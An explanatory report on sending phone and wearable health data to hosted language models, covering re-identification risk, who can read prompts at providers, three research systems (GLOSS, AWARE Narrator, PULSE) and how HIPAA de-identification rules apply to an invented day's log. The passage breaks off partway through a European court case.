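# Sending health data to hosted language models: removing location and network identifiers, and what that protects

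## What a phone health record contains and who can see it

Passive sensing is the continuous collection of data by a phone or wearable without the person entering anything. Researchers, clinicians and app makers use it between appointments to track things like how far someone travelled, how they slept and how often they unlocked their phone. Some now send the results to a large language model, usually a hosted one, which runs on its provider's servers and is reached over the internet through a programming interface (API). The text they send, called the prompt, then leaves their control. Senders commonly remove or replace the items that most obviously identify a person, such as GPS coordinates and Wi-Fi names, and in the United States they also rely on a contract under the health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996). How much either precaution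 protects the person depends on what the record contains and who can read it.

### What the phone collects

Passive data come from sensors and the phone's logs. Most studies also collect active data, which the person enters, typically in a short survey or diary entry. Alam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, reviewed 47 studies of people with a diagnosed mental illness and found that 28 used geolocation. Clinicians hope such data will give early warning. In some of the schizophrenia research cited in the review, patients' movement and sleep changed several days before a relapse.

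*GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that answers questions about sensing data, describes a setup that records a phone's latitude, longitude, altitude and Wi-Fi network name once a minute. A Garmin watch adds a heart-rate reading every 30 seconds. If no readings are missed, that makes 1,440 positions and 2,880 heart-rate readings per person per day, in addition to call logs, phone locks and unlocks, and the times apps are opened and closed. *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)* also lists Bluetooth among its data streams. Bluetooth can register nearby phones, so a record may hold traces of people who never joined the study.

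Typed text is the least predictable part of the record, because a participant can name any person or place in it. *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) drew on a study in which 407 adult cancer survivors spent five weeks answering three surveys a day and writing brief diary entries about what was driving their emotions.

The log below is invented and shortened to five lines. It covers Tuesday 10 March 2026 for a participant with the code u07.

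| Line | Time | Stream | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:40 | Wi-Fi | joined "Marchetti Family" |
| 2 | 07:25 | Wi-Fi | joined "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" |
| 3 | 09:10 | Heart rate | 88 beats per minute |
| 4 | 12:05 | GPS | 45.51892, -122.67925 |
| 5 | 12:20 | Typed note | "Wiped out after this morning. Sitting on Alder Street till it passes." |

The coordinates fall in Pioneer Courthouse Square, a public square in Portland, Oregon. The fifth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 1.1 metres, which is finer than a phone's GPS usually manages. Even without that precision, line 1 gives a likely surname and line 2 a likely illness. Perhaps u07 is a nurse or drove a relative to the clinic, but line 5 makes those explanations less plausible.

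### Why anyone wants a language model to read it

Raw sensing data are nearly unreadable for the people who most want to use them. Choube and colleagues interviewed three psychologists who work with such data and rated their own coding skill at 3.34 out of 10 on average. The psychologists relied on a dashboard and had to ask technical colleagues for anything it did not show. With GLOSS, they could instead type a question, such as why someone reported a stressful Monday evening, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would write code to investigate it. GLOSS answered 88% of about 60 factual questions correctly, compared with 29% for a simpler method that retrieved sensor records as text and had the model do the arithmetic itself. Researchers who already knew sensing data wrote those questions, so GLOSS might do worse on clinicians' own questions.

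Phone data appeals to support programmes because people may skip a survey just when help would be relevant. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, predict whether a cancer survivor would report being available for support at a given moment. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on "yes" and "no" cases. Guessing would score 0.5. Without that moment's diary entry, the model scored 0.542 from a fixed summary of the day and 0.713 when it could query the phone data over several rounds.

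That is a real gap, but the test was retrospective, it covered only 50 people (90% of them women), and the querying version also had more history and personal comparisons to draw on. Wang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gain to the model's reasoning alone. Their caveat matters for privacy because the better predictions came with freer access to detail.

Some uses don't need minute-by-minute data. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash, a hosted Google model, people's demographics, aggregated wearable statistics and another model's health inferences. Gemini wrote personal health summaries, which board-certified physicians rated without knowing which version they were reading.

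### One request, from the phone to the provider's logs

By the time a nurse on u07's study asks the system how u07 coped after Tuesday's dialysis, several parties have already handled the data needed for the answer.

The first copy sits on the phone, where anyone who can unlock it may be able to reach it. The phone's maker may also hold some of the same day's data, collected separately. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) decoded the traffic of an iPhone 8 and found that it sent its precise position to Apple when location services were on. No message carried a direct identifier of the user or the handset, but some usage messages carried session identifiers that lasted at least 106 days, long enough to link one phone's records over months. With location off, the phone still sent the hardware address of the Wi-Fi access point it was using. These results come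 from one old handset and may not hold for current iPhones. If a research team deletes coordinates before calling a language model, that does not remove any copy already sent to the phone's maker.

The sensing app then uploads its data, often to a supplier first. In *Environmental deprivation is associated with reward processing impairments and negative symptoms*, a study of schizophrenia, phones recorded a position every ten minutes and whenever the participant moved more than ten metres. The data were stored encrypted on servers run by the company Ilumivu until the researchers downloaded them to their own server. Consumer products pass data along in a similar way. The wristband in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), designed for low- and middle-income countries, sends readings by Bluetooth to a phone app. The app passes them to a cloud service that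 calls OpenAI's models. Users sign up with a phone number and can ask questions through WhatsApp, which involves another company.

The study server holds the fullest version of the record. The research team and whoever administers the server can read it, and an intruder would get everything the study has collected so far. Other researchers may also receive the data later. Wang and colleagues, for example, obtained their cancer survivors' data by collaborating with the team that had run the original study, with approval from an ethics board. Such sharing is normal and usually desirable, but it means that the people who read a record in 2026 may not be the ones the participant met when signing up.

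Next, the study's software builds the prompt, which is the sender's last chance to remove anything. GLOSS limits what goes out by running model-written code on the study's own computer and sending back mostly aggregated results. This greatly reduces the amount of data sent, but it helps less when the question is which Wi-Fi network someone was on, because the result is the network's name. Choube and colleagues had to replace most network names with placeholders in the answers they published.

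Encryption protects the prompt in transit until someone decrypts it. For requests to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt the prompt inside the chosen region. The model runs on rented machines. OpenAI's list of subcontractors, updated in July 2026, includes six cloud infrastructure suppliers, among them Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. These companies hold the hardware, but nothing in the list suggests that their staff read prompts.

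People are more likely to read the logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It keeps files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them, so a month of GPS data uploaded as a file can remain for longer than 30 days. Approved customers can have their content kept out of the monitoring logs under contract terms that include exceptions.

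OpenAI encrypts stored business data and does not train its models on it by default, but some employees and outside contractors can see it. According to a privacy FAQ that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026, OpenAI limits access to specialised contractors and to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. The contractors include TaskUs and Accenture, which both moderate API content, TaskUs from the Philippines and Accenture from the Philippines, the United States and Canada. They receive samples only of content that OpenAI's models have flagged as breaking its policies, and the review platform keeps those samples only during the review. How often a patient's diary would be flagged is unknown, though a note about self-harm seems likelier to be flagged than a step count.

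Who can read a prompt depends on which company hosts the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does not pass prompts to OpenAI. Microsoft employees can review a prompt only if the monitoring system has flagged it or tied it to a suspicious pattern, and a manager has given time-limited approval. With Microsoft's permission, customers can switch off both prompt storage and human review, though automated checks may continue. If a study reports only that it "used GPT-4o", readers therefore can't tell who could see its prompts.

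An intruder at the provider would find whatever prompts were still in the logs. A court can get more, because it can order any of these organisations to hand data over, or to keep data they would otherwise delete, as a US court did with ChatGPT logs in 2025. The model's answer goes back to the nurse, quite possibly with the clinic's name in it, and from there into a chart, an email or a published example.

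### Identifiers, codes and matching

A direct identifier, such as the phone number a wristband user enters at sign-up, points to one person or device by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other items. For example, forty people might have been at the Larkmoor clinic on the morning of 10 March, but only one of them may match a particular age and neighbourhood.

Most quasi-identifiers expose people through linkage, which means matching one set of records against another. Suppose a property register shows two Marchetti households in the city, and one is where u07's phone is at night. Anyone who makes that match can attach a first name and an address to the dialysis visits, which is re-identification. Leith notes from earlier research that a few coarse points in space and time can single out most individuals.

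Replacing a name with the code "u07" is an example of pseudonymisation. The study kept a list that links the code to the name, much as the schizophrenia researchers stored GPS data under identification codes, separately from participants' identities. Someone who stole the log without the list could not use the code to find the name. The code leaves the rest of the record unchanged, however, and line 1 still contains a surname.

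De-identification goes further, removing or altering identifiers until nobody can reasonably tie the data to a person. A possible de-identified version of u07's day is "2026: one clinic visit, heart rate 88, reported tiredness", which would be nearly useless to a nurse who wanted to know what happened on Tuesday.

### Whom HIPAA covers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote and enforces HIPAA's Privacy Rule. The rule binds "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and care providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. It covers protected health information (PHI), which is information that a covered entity or one of its contractors holds about a person's health, care or payment for care, and that identifies the person or could reasonably do so.

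A contractor that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf, for purposes such as data analysis, is a business associate. It must sign a written agreement and is directly liable under parts of the HIPAA rules, as HHS explains in *Covered Entities and Business Associates*. A company whose model processes a hospital's identifiable prompts is a business associate, and its specific commitments depend on the agreement.

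HIPAA may or may not cover the same five lines, depending on who collects them. If u07's dialysis clinic collects them to guide treatment, they are PHI. If u07 installs a fitness app whose maker does no work for a clinic or an insurer, HIPAA does not apply to that maker, even if line 2 plainly points to kidney disease. De-identified data are also outside the rule, and HHS does not restrict their use or disclosure. A covered entity can de-identify data by having a qualified expert make a formal determination, or by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier and having no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

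## What three sensing studies send to a hosted model

Researchers who connect a language model to phone data have to decide how much of the log to put in the prompt. GLOSS keeps the log in the lab and sends the model the results of running code on it. AWARE Narrator, a 2024 tool, sends each logged event as an English sentence. PULSE, the 2026 system that predicted when cancer survivors were available for support, lets the model run eight fixed queries and sends back the results. None of the three needs a participant's name, but each sends material that someone could use to identify the participant.

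### GLOSS runs its code in the lab

GLOSS consists of eight agents, each of which is GPT-4o with its own instructions, and each passes text to the next. The model writes code without seeing the data, working from descriptions of each database and of some ready-made functions for reading it. The script runs inside a Docker container, a sealed environment that stops faulty code from damaging the lab's machine. Choube and colleagues write that they "do not share large chunks of raw data with GPT".

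That description is fair for many questions. One query asked whether participant test007 was likely to leave the house the next day. GLOSS answered that over the previous two days the person had visited 10 significant places and travelled about 36.8 kilometres, with a largest displacement of 18.8 kilometres. Those three figures replaced the 2,880 positions that two days produce at one position a minute.

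The evaluation also contained questions that no statistic can answer. Seven researchers wrote 122 questions about an imaginary participant, and Choube and colleagues filled in each one twice with real codes and dates. That made 244 queries about 12 participants, who had contributed 913 participant-days of data between them. One query asked for the "names of all Wi-Fi networks u010 connected" to on 11 June 2023 between 10 am and 7 pm. Applied to that query, the design works like this:

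1. The question goes to the planning agent with a list of the available databases. This first request to OpenAI already contains the code u010, the date and the hours.
2. The next-step agent checks whether the system has an answer. It has none yet, so the information-seeking agent writes a request for u010's Wi-Fi connections.
3. The database manager picks the functions that read the Wi-Fi table and passes their descriptions to the code-writing agent.
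4. The code-writing agent produces a short Python script. The sample function that Choube and colleagues print takes the participant's code as an input, so "u010" presumably appears in the script too.
5. The lab's computer runs the script. At one record a minute, nine hours give up to 540 rows. The script drops the repeats and returns, say, four names.
6. The four names go to OpenAI. One agent puts them into a sentence, another merges the sentence into a running answer, the next-step agent checks that answer, and a presentation agent formats it for the person who asked.

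The 540 rows stay in the lab, but the network names are sent to GPT-4o at least four times, because four agents need them and every agent is a call to that model. If the researchers studying u07 had asked the same question about 10 March, they would have sent "Marchetti Family" and "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" to OpenAI, even though nearly all of the table would have stayed in the lab.

Numbers can also be sent in raw form. Another query asked which network u013 was on when their heart rate went over 120. GLOSS listed the individual times to the second, and the printed version leaves out 92 lines of them. Choube and colleagues criticise the answer as too verbose. The answer also shows that aggregation depends on how GPT-4o writes the script, since they describe no check on the size or content of a result before it is sent.

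The question also doesn't reliably predict which data the script will use. The researchers ran 210 of the queries through GLOSS three times each, and it gave the same answer all three times for only 66% of them. When asked for u010's most mobile day in a week, it counted steps in one run and compared GPS positions in another. An ethics board that approved the question would not have known whether the script would use step counts or GPS positions.

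People can also put identifying details in their questions. The psychologists whom Choube and colleagues interviewed tried GLOSS on part of the data from their own project on adolescents' mental health, typing whatever questions they wanted. If one had typed a teenager's name, nothing in the published design would have kept the name from reaching OpenAI.

### Placeholders in the printed answers

The sample answers in the GLOSS paper hide both coordinates and network names. One answer, about a stressful evening for participant u011, gives positions as "(latitude1, longitude1)" and so on. Network names usually appear as "[anonymized network]" or a tag for an institution's Wi-Fi. One real name remains, "xfinitywifi", but Comcast uses it for hotspots across the United States, so it reveals little about anyone.

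Choube and colleagues do not say when they made these replacements. If software swapped the values before GPT-4o received them, OpenAI never had the originals. If the researchers edited GPT-4o's answers for publication, OpenAI did have them, because GPT-4o would have needed the real values to write those answers. The second seems more likely, because the paper follows each result from the script through the agents without mentioning a masking step, the placeholders come in several styles, and leaving "xfinitywifi" alone looks like one person's judgement about which names were risky. But a filter with a list of harmless names could also have left it alone, so this is a guess.

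*Vital Insight* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares three authors with GLOSS, reports sending the model labels such as "home" in place of GPS positions and removing identifiable Wi-Fi names by hand. Removing names by hand is practical when researchers prepare the data once. GLOSS fetches fresh results for every question, so a person or a program would have to check each result before it goes to the model.

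Choube and colleagues rely on their arrangement with OpenAI to protect the data after they arrive. They write that their GPT-4o deployment "was HIPAA compliant" and that OpenAI "did not retain any queries for training their models". The second statement covers only training, so it does not rule out that OpenAI stored the queries for another purpose, such as abuse monitoring. OpenAI's commitments under the HIPAA claim depend on a contract that the paper does not describe.

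The evaluation also sent data to OpenAI that GLOSS alone would have withheld, because the simpler method Choube and colleagues tested for comparison passed the sensor records it retrieved straight to GPT-4o. That method's answer to a question about test006 lists separate phone calls with their lengths in seconds. Any lab that compares a careful design with a less careful one has this problem, because participants' data go through both.

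### AWARE Narrator sends sentences

AWARE is an open-source app that researchers use to record phone data. In *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024) converted its records into lines of text, each with a time, a sensor and a plain description. A line may record that the phone joined a named Wi-Fi network, that it detected another nearby, or that the user typed a particular sentence. Participants can mask the typed text. The app replaces contacts' phone numbers with codes, so a call is recorded as going to "person 6".

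Location gets the most processing. The software groups GPS positions into clusters 50 metres across, looks up the centre of each on a map the researchers made or through Google Maps, and writes out the street address. It treats the cluster with the most positions between 8 pm and 4 am as home, and gives every other place's distance from home. Someone with only the raw coordinates would have to do this work to learn the same things. If the researchers choose Google Maps, Google also receives the cluster centres, probably including the one for the participant's home, before any language model receives anything.

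The lines for home contain only the word "home", but its position can be worked out from the addresses and distances in the other lines. If one line puts a café 3,100 metres from home, then home lies on a circle of that radius around the café. A second address and distance give another circle, which crosses the first in at most two places, and a third usually settles which one is home. The tool prints distances to a tenth of a metre, but the clustering blurs them by some tens of metres, so this method would probably narrow the location to a few neighbouring buildings.

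Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on one week of data from a university student in Melbourne, chosen because the student's record was unusually complete. In the sample they print, with some numbers and street names changed, the student called the same person three times in under a minute while more than three kilometres from home, and the third call lasted 610 seconds. The researchers asked GPT-4o about a day of such data, and its answers included a list of places the student often visited, one of them with a street number.

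They also tested whether models could estimate the student's mental health. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku each wrote summaries of the seven days. Each model then read all three sets of summaries and rated the student's depression, anxiety and stress, so each company received the summaries written by the other two companies' models. All nine depression ratings were mild or moderate, but the student's own questionnaire score was in the normal range. Any company that logged the exchange would have held a mistaken suggestion of depression alongside an account of where the student went.

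Zhang and colleagues note that users can leave sensitive items out of the narrative, and they suggest running the whole process on the phone. The trial was a demonstration with models that are now old, and newer systems such as GLOSS and PULSE use code for the counting. But AWARE still offers the tool on its website, with a link to the code.

### PULSE sends little location and a lot of biography

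In PULSE, the model chooses from eight queries that Wang and colleagues wrote in advance. For location, these return distance travelled, time at home and how widely the person's positions varied, but never coordinates. The study's list of sensor streams does not include Wi-Fi. A badly chosen request from the model therefore can't release a position, as it could in GLOSS. Using fixed queries makes the system less flexible, because the model cannot investigate anything the researchers did not foresee.

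The rest of the prompt is much more personal. It includes a profile of the participant with demographic details, cancer type, treatment history and psychological test scores. In one version of the system, it also includes the diary entry the participant has just written. The version without the current entry can still receive snippets of earlier ones through a query that looks for similar days in the participant's past. One prediction took about 88,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which comes to roughly seven million per participant over the whole test. Much of that is presumably the same text sent again at each turn.

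The model also receives other people's entries. Wang and colleagues instructed it to retrieve 10 to 20 similar cases, with their mood and availability ratings, from 349 participants outside the test group. The results cover 50 people, but the prompts could contain diary text from many of the 349. If one of the 349 later asked for their data to be deleted, the lab would have to search the prompts for all 50 people to find out what it had sent.

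Wang and colleagues describe the model's inputs as de-identified and say that numeric study identifiers replaced the participants' IDs. In this report's terms, that is pseudonymisation if anyone kept the list linking the two. Replacing the IDs doesn't change what participants wrote, and one December entry printed in the paper, from participant 089, mentions a close friend's funeral that day and the declining health of the writer's mother.

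The table compares the three systems. The GLOSS column describes the main evaluation and leaves out the simpler system that Choube and colleagues compared with GLOSS.

| | GLOSS | AWARE Narrator | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | OpenAI | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| People in the test | 12 participants | One student, for one week | 50 participants, with examples from a pool of 349 others |
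| What the model works from | Results of scripts run in the lab | One sentence per logged event | Results of eight fixed queries, a profile and a memory file |
| Location | Whatever the script returns, which can include coordinates unless the lab masks them | Street addresses and distance from home | Distance travelled, time at home, variation in position |
| Wi-Fi names | Yes, if the question calls for them and the lab does not mask them | Yes, both joined and nearby networks | None listed |
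| Typed text | None collected from the phone | Keyboard and notification text, unless masked | Diary entries |
| Label for the participant | A code such as u010 | None needed | A numeric study ID in the lab's data |

### What a stable code lets the provider connect

A provider knows from the account which customer sent a request. If the customer is a research lab, the account might cover hundreds of participants. A code like u010 separates the lab's requests by person. Anyone with access to the stored prompts could search for "u010" and read everything the lab had asked about that participant, without needing the list that connects the code to a name.

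Participant test006 appears in several of the examples that Choube and colleagues print:

- On 4 June 2024, test006 reported high stress at about 7 pm. The phone changed Wi-Fi network at 19:03, and the person was cycling ten minutes later.
- From 8 to 13 June, test006 spent more than 37 hours on calls, according to GLOSS.
- On 1 August, the phone was on an institution's Wi-Fi from 5:05 until 8:31 in the morning, and again from 8:42 until 10:37. By 4 pm it was on a public hotspot.
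- A question about 28 September asked for a type of sensor data that GLOSS did not have.

Each item reveals little by itself, but together they suggest someone who lives or works at a particular institution, starts early, cycles and had a bad evening in June. The dates span 116 days.

Those are the dates of the data, and Choube and colleagues may have sent all the questions within a week, which would make the connection easier. Under OpenAI's default 30-day limit on monitoring logs, a question sent in January would normally have been deleted before another arrived in June. A lab that asks about four months of someone's life in one afternoon puts all four months into the same log. If the original network names did reach OpenAI, someone reading that log could also use the published paper to find the answer about test006 in the log by its code and date, and see which names the placeholders had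 replaced.

Some systems include information in each request that links it to the previous one. Le, Choube and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Network for Suggesting and Correcting Human Activity*, adapted GLOSS to label what 11 people were doing at each point in the day. They divided the day into windows and sent the model its notes on the previous window with each new one. The notes printed in the paper begin with the participant's code, "pilot2", followed by the date and the hour. The possible labels included sleeping and using the bathroom. The system's labels agreed with the participants' own 75% of the time with one-hour windows and 63% with two-hour windows, which gives researchers some reason to prefer the more detailed record.

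PULSE does something similar with a memory file for each person, which grew to about 50,000 characters by the end of the test. The model receives all the accumulated notes at each later prediction, so a provider could link a person's requests without a code. The model's data queries take no participant number, because each prediction starts a separate program that serves only one person's data.

A lab using GLOSS could easily remove the stable code. Its software could replace u010 with a random code for each question and change it back on the lab's computer before the script runs. GLOSS would lose nothing, because it keeps no history between questions. The PULSE researchers tested their system without the notes that the model added after each prediction. Balanced accuracy fell by about 0.025 on whether people wanted to change how they felt, and showed no consistent change on the other three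 main measures. That loss is small, but the test left the rest of the memory file in place, so it measured only part of what PULSE could lose.

Random codes hide only the label, so if two requests both mention "Marchetti Family" at bedtime, anyone who reads them can tell they concern the same household, whatever codes the lab used.

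## The HIPAA Safe Harbor list applied to one day's phone log

Suppose u07's dialysis clinic collected the five lines from 10 March, which makes them PHI, and a nurse there wants a hosted model to read them. If the clinic de-identifies the log first, it needs no HIPAA agreement with the model's provider. The clinic would have to do this on its own machines, because a request asking the hosted model to strip the identifiers would already contain them.

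Safe Harbor is the simpler of HIPAA's two routes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists 18 kinds of identifier, lettered A to R, that the clinic must remove for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Item | What must go | Where it might turn up in phone data |
|---|---|---|
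| A | Names | Contacts, diary entries, some Wi-Fi names |
| B | Places smaller than a state, including street addresses, cities, counties, ZIP codes and "their equivalent geocodes" | GPS positions |
| C | All parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89 unless grouped as "90 or older" | Time stamps, profiles |
| D, E, F | Telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses | Call logs, app accounts |
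| G to K | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | Notifications, typed text |
| L, M | Vehicle and device identifiers and serial numbers | Hardware addresses, Bluetooth records |
| N, O | Web addresses and IP addresses | Browsing and network logs |
| P, Q | Biometric identifiers such as voice prints, and full-face photographs | Recordings, selfies |
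| R | "Any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code" | Participant codes, unusual Wi-Fi names |

### The five lines

Safe Harbor requires removing the coordinates in line 4, because a latitude and longitude are a geocode for a spot far smaller than the state of Oregon. Rounding them does not help much, since even one decimal place identifies a rectangle of roughly 11 by 8 kilometres.

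The only exception under item B is for ZIP codes. The clinic may keep the first three digits if all the ZIP codes that begin with them together contain more than 20,000 people. Otherwise it must write 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that fall short, including 893, around Ely in eastern Nevada. The list uses the 2000 census, and HHS tells organisations to check newer figures. Pioneer Courthouse Square is in 97204, and the prefix 972 covers Portland, so the clinic can replace the coordinates with "972".

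"Tuesday 10 March 2026" becomes "2026". HHS rules out anything "more specific than the year of an event", which on a literal reading includes the weekday and the clock times. It applies the same rule to the dates of test results, so the clinic can keep the 88 beats per minute in line 3 but must remove 09:10. It is less clear whether the clinic could write that line 2 came 45 minutes after line 1. That gives no date, but HHS also forbids "parts or derivatives" of the listed items, such as initials, and does not say whether a gap between two times is a derivative.

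Wi-Fi names are not on the list, but "Marchetti Family" must be removed because it contains the surname of u07 or someone in the household. If the network had been called "BlueHeron-5G", the clinic would have had to consider item R, which HHS explains as any feature that could identify a particular person, such as an occupation recorded as "current President of State University". A network name that only one household uses plausibly fits, since anyone who located the network would have found the home. "xfinitywifi" would not fit, because many locations use that name. If the log had included the router's hardware address or the phone's IP address, items M and O would have covered them directly.

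"Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" is the hardest of the five to judge. A clinic could argue for keeping it, because it is not unique to u07 (everyone in the waiting room can join the network) and HHS does not require organisations to remove the names of care providers. But the name can be traced to one street address, and a reader of the log can tell that u07 was there. Item B would clearly have applied if the phone had recorded the visit as a GPS position, so removing the name is safer.

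Line 5 is free text, but HHS still requires identifiers to be removed from it if they are recognisable as identifiers. HHS says that intake notes containing only the words "Newark, NJ" may keep them, because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or a car accident. u07 writes about sitting on Alder Street, which is clearly u07's own location, so the street name must be removed.

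| Line | Before | After | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | u07, Tuesday 10 March 2026 | K4T9, 2026 | C, R |
| 1 | 06:40, joined "Marchetti Family" | Joined [network] | A, C |
| 2 | 07:25, joined "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" | Joined [network] | B, C |
| 3 | 09:10, heart rate 88 | Heart rate 88 | C |
| 4 | 12:05, GPS 45.51892, -122.67925 | ZIP area 972 | B, C |
| 5 | 12:20, "Wiped out after this morning. Sitting on Alder Street till it passes." | "Wiped out after this morning. Sitting on [street] till it passes." | B, C |

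Safe Harbor requires removing the names of relatives, employers and household members, but not of friends, so a friend's name in a diary can stay unless the clinic knows that it would identify the patient. The PULSE entry about a close friend's funeral and a mother's failing health contains no listed identifier once the date is removed.

### What a model could still do with the stripped log

A nurse using a model on the stripped version could learn that someone in the Portland area joined two networks, had a heart rate of 88 at some point in 2026 and felt exhausted after one particular morning. The nurse could not learn whether the exhaustion followed dialysis, because no reference to dialysis remains in the log. With a hundred stripped days, the model could count the notes about tiredness and average the heart rates, but it could not determine whether the tired days were becoming more frequent.

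The nurse's question is also a problem because "How did u07 cope after Tuesday's dialysis?" contains a weekday, a treatment and a participant code. The GLOSS query about u010's Wi-Fi networks contained a full date and a range of hours, so it would have failed Safe Harbor before any script had run. The clinic's software would have to look up the right day locally and send the model a question without a date.

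The clinic could restore much of the log's usefulness by writing "a dialysis clinic" in line 2, since the list doesn't include types of place. But if the request comes from Larkmoor's own account, the provider can work out which clinic it was, and the list doesn't cover the sender's identity.

### Codes and hashes

HHS says item R covers clinical trial record numbers, and u07 looks very much like one. An exception allows codes that let the clinic itself re-identify a record later, as long as the clinic does not derive the code from information about the person, use or disclose it for any other purpose, or disclose how to reverse it.

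A code that only reflects the order in which people joined the study probably meets the condition about derivation. The condition about other purposes is easier to break, for example if "u07" also appears in staff emails, on sample tubes and in a published paper. The stripped log therefore has a new code, K4T9, which the clinic would create only for requests to the model.

Some organisations prefer to hash identifiers rather than keep a list of codes. A hash function turns an input such as a phone number into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and there is no direct way to reverse the function. HHS still treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifying code, because the recipient can hash likely inputs until one matches.

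Adding a secret key prevents that, but the clinic has still derived the code from the patient's data, and HHS says Safe Harbor generally requires removing such codes. HHS accepts keyed hashes under Expert Determination if nobody discloses the key. So K4T9 can stay if it came from a random list, while a keyed hash of u07's phone number would need an expert's approval, even though the provider could not tell the two kinds of code apart by looking at them.

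### What the clinic knows

Removing every listed item is not enough if the clinic has actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. HHS defines this as "clear and direct knowledge" and gives four examples:

- The record describes the patient as a former president of the state university.
- The researcher who will receive the data has a relative in it, and would recognise the relative's unusual series of operations.
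- The patient gave birth to an exceptional number of children at once, and the press reported it.
- Someone has told the organisation that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify patients.

HHS does not expect an organisation to assume that every recipient can re-identify stripped data, even if the organisation knows of published methods for doing so. That made sense when HHS was preparing the guidance, around a workshop in 2010, because linking records took skill and time. The reasoning is weaker when the recipient runs a model that can read the whole record and, in some products, search the web.

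A clinic that tested its own stripped notes and saw a model name one of its patients would have direct knowledge that at least that record could be identified, unlike a clinic that had only read about such tests. The actual-knowledge condition therefore gives a clinic that wants to rely on Safe Harbor a reason not to test.

HHS says that data properly de-identified by either Safe Harbor or Expert Determination still carry a risk of identification that is "very small" but "not zero".

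### Asking an expert

Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgement instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HHS does not require a particular degree or set a number for "very small".

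According to HHS, linking a stripped record to a name requires a distinctive record, a source that contains names, and a way to relate the two. Year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, by one estimate HHS cites. A full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The price of the source also matters. HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina.

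An expert could let the clinic keep details that Safe Harbor removes, perhaps the month, the word "dialysis" and the gaps between events. HHS considers the timing of events inside a hospital lower risk because few people have a second record to match it against. A model provider would not normally have Larkmoor's appointment book, but it would know that the request came from Larkmoor, and the expert would have to count that as information available to the recipient.

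Repeated questions make the expert's job harder. HHS says an expert who approves two versions of the same data must make sure nobody can combine them to identify a patient. Each prompt about u07 is in effect another version, sent to the same company. If the clinic gives u07's age in one question and neighbourhood in another, the company has both.

An expert can approve a method as well as a fixed data set. PULSE's eight queries would suit that approach because the expert could examine everything they can return, though the diary text would need separate treatment. GLOSS writes a new script each time, and its answers can change from one run to the next, so it is hard to see how an expert could vouch for them unless the lab added a check on what leaves the machine.

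Some experts also put an end date on their approval, because computing power and public data change. After that date, the clinic needs a new assessment before it sends more data, but data already sent haven't necessarily become identifiable.

### Keeping the dates under an agreement

A clinic or researcher who needs real dates has a middle option, the limited data set, which is still PHI. The organisation removes 16 kinds of direct identifier. The list is much like Safe Harbor's, but it doesn't include dates and has no catch-all. Dates, town, state and the full ZIP code can stay.

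That would leave the date, the clock times, the heart rate, "Portland, Oregon 97204" and probably the code u07 in u07's log. "Marchetti" would still be removed as a name. "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" could probably stay, because no item on the list clearly matches it. It is unclear whether the coordinates could stay, since the list removes "postal address information" and does not mention geocodes.

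In exchange, the recipient must sign a data use agreement in which it promises to use the data only as agreed, safeguard them, report any violation it learns of, and not identify or contact the people they describe. It must hold its agents to the same terms, which for a model provider could mean several subcontractors. If the clinic learns of a pattern of serious violations and cannot end it, it must stop sending data and report the problem to the US health secretary.

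HIPAA also allows the use of a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations. A research team studying fatigue after dialysis could use one. The nurse could not if the question was asked in order to treat u07.

### A European ruling that depends on who holds the data

Under European law, the same record can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) explains when. The case arose from how the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, handled a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017.

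The SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They registered with proof of identity, then submitted comments through a form that gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with the codes but without the names. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names.

Several people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court to consider a remaining argument.

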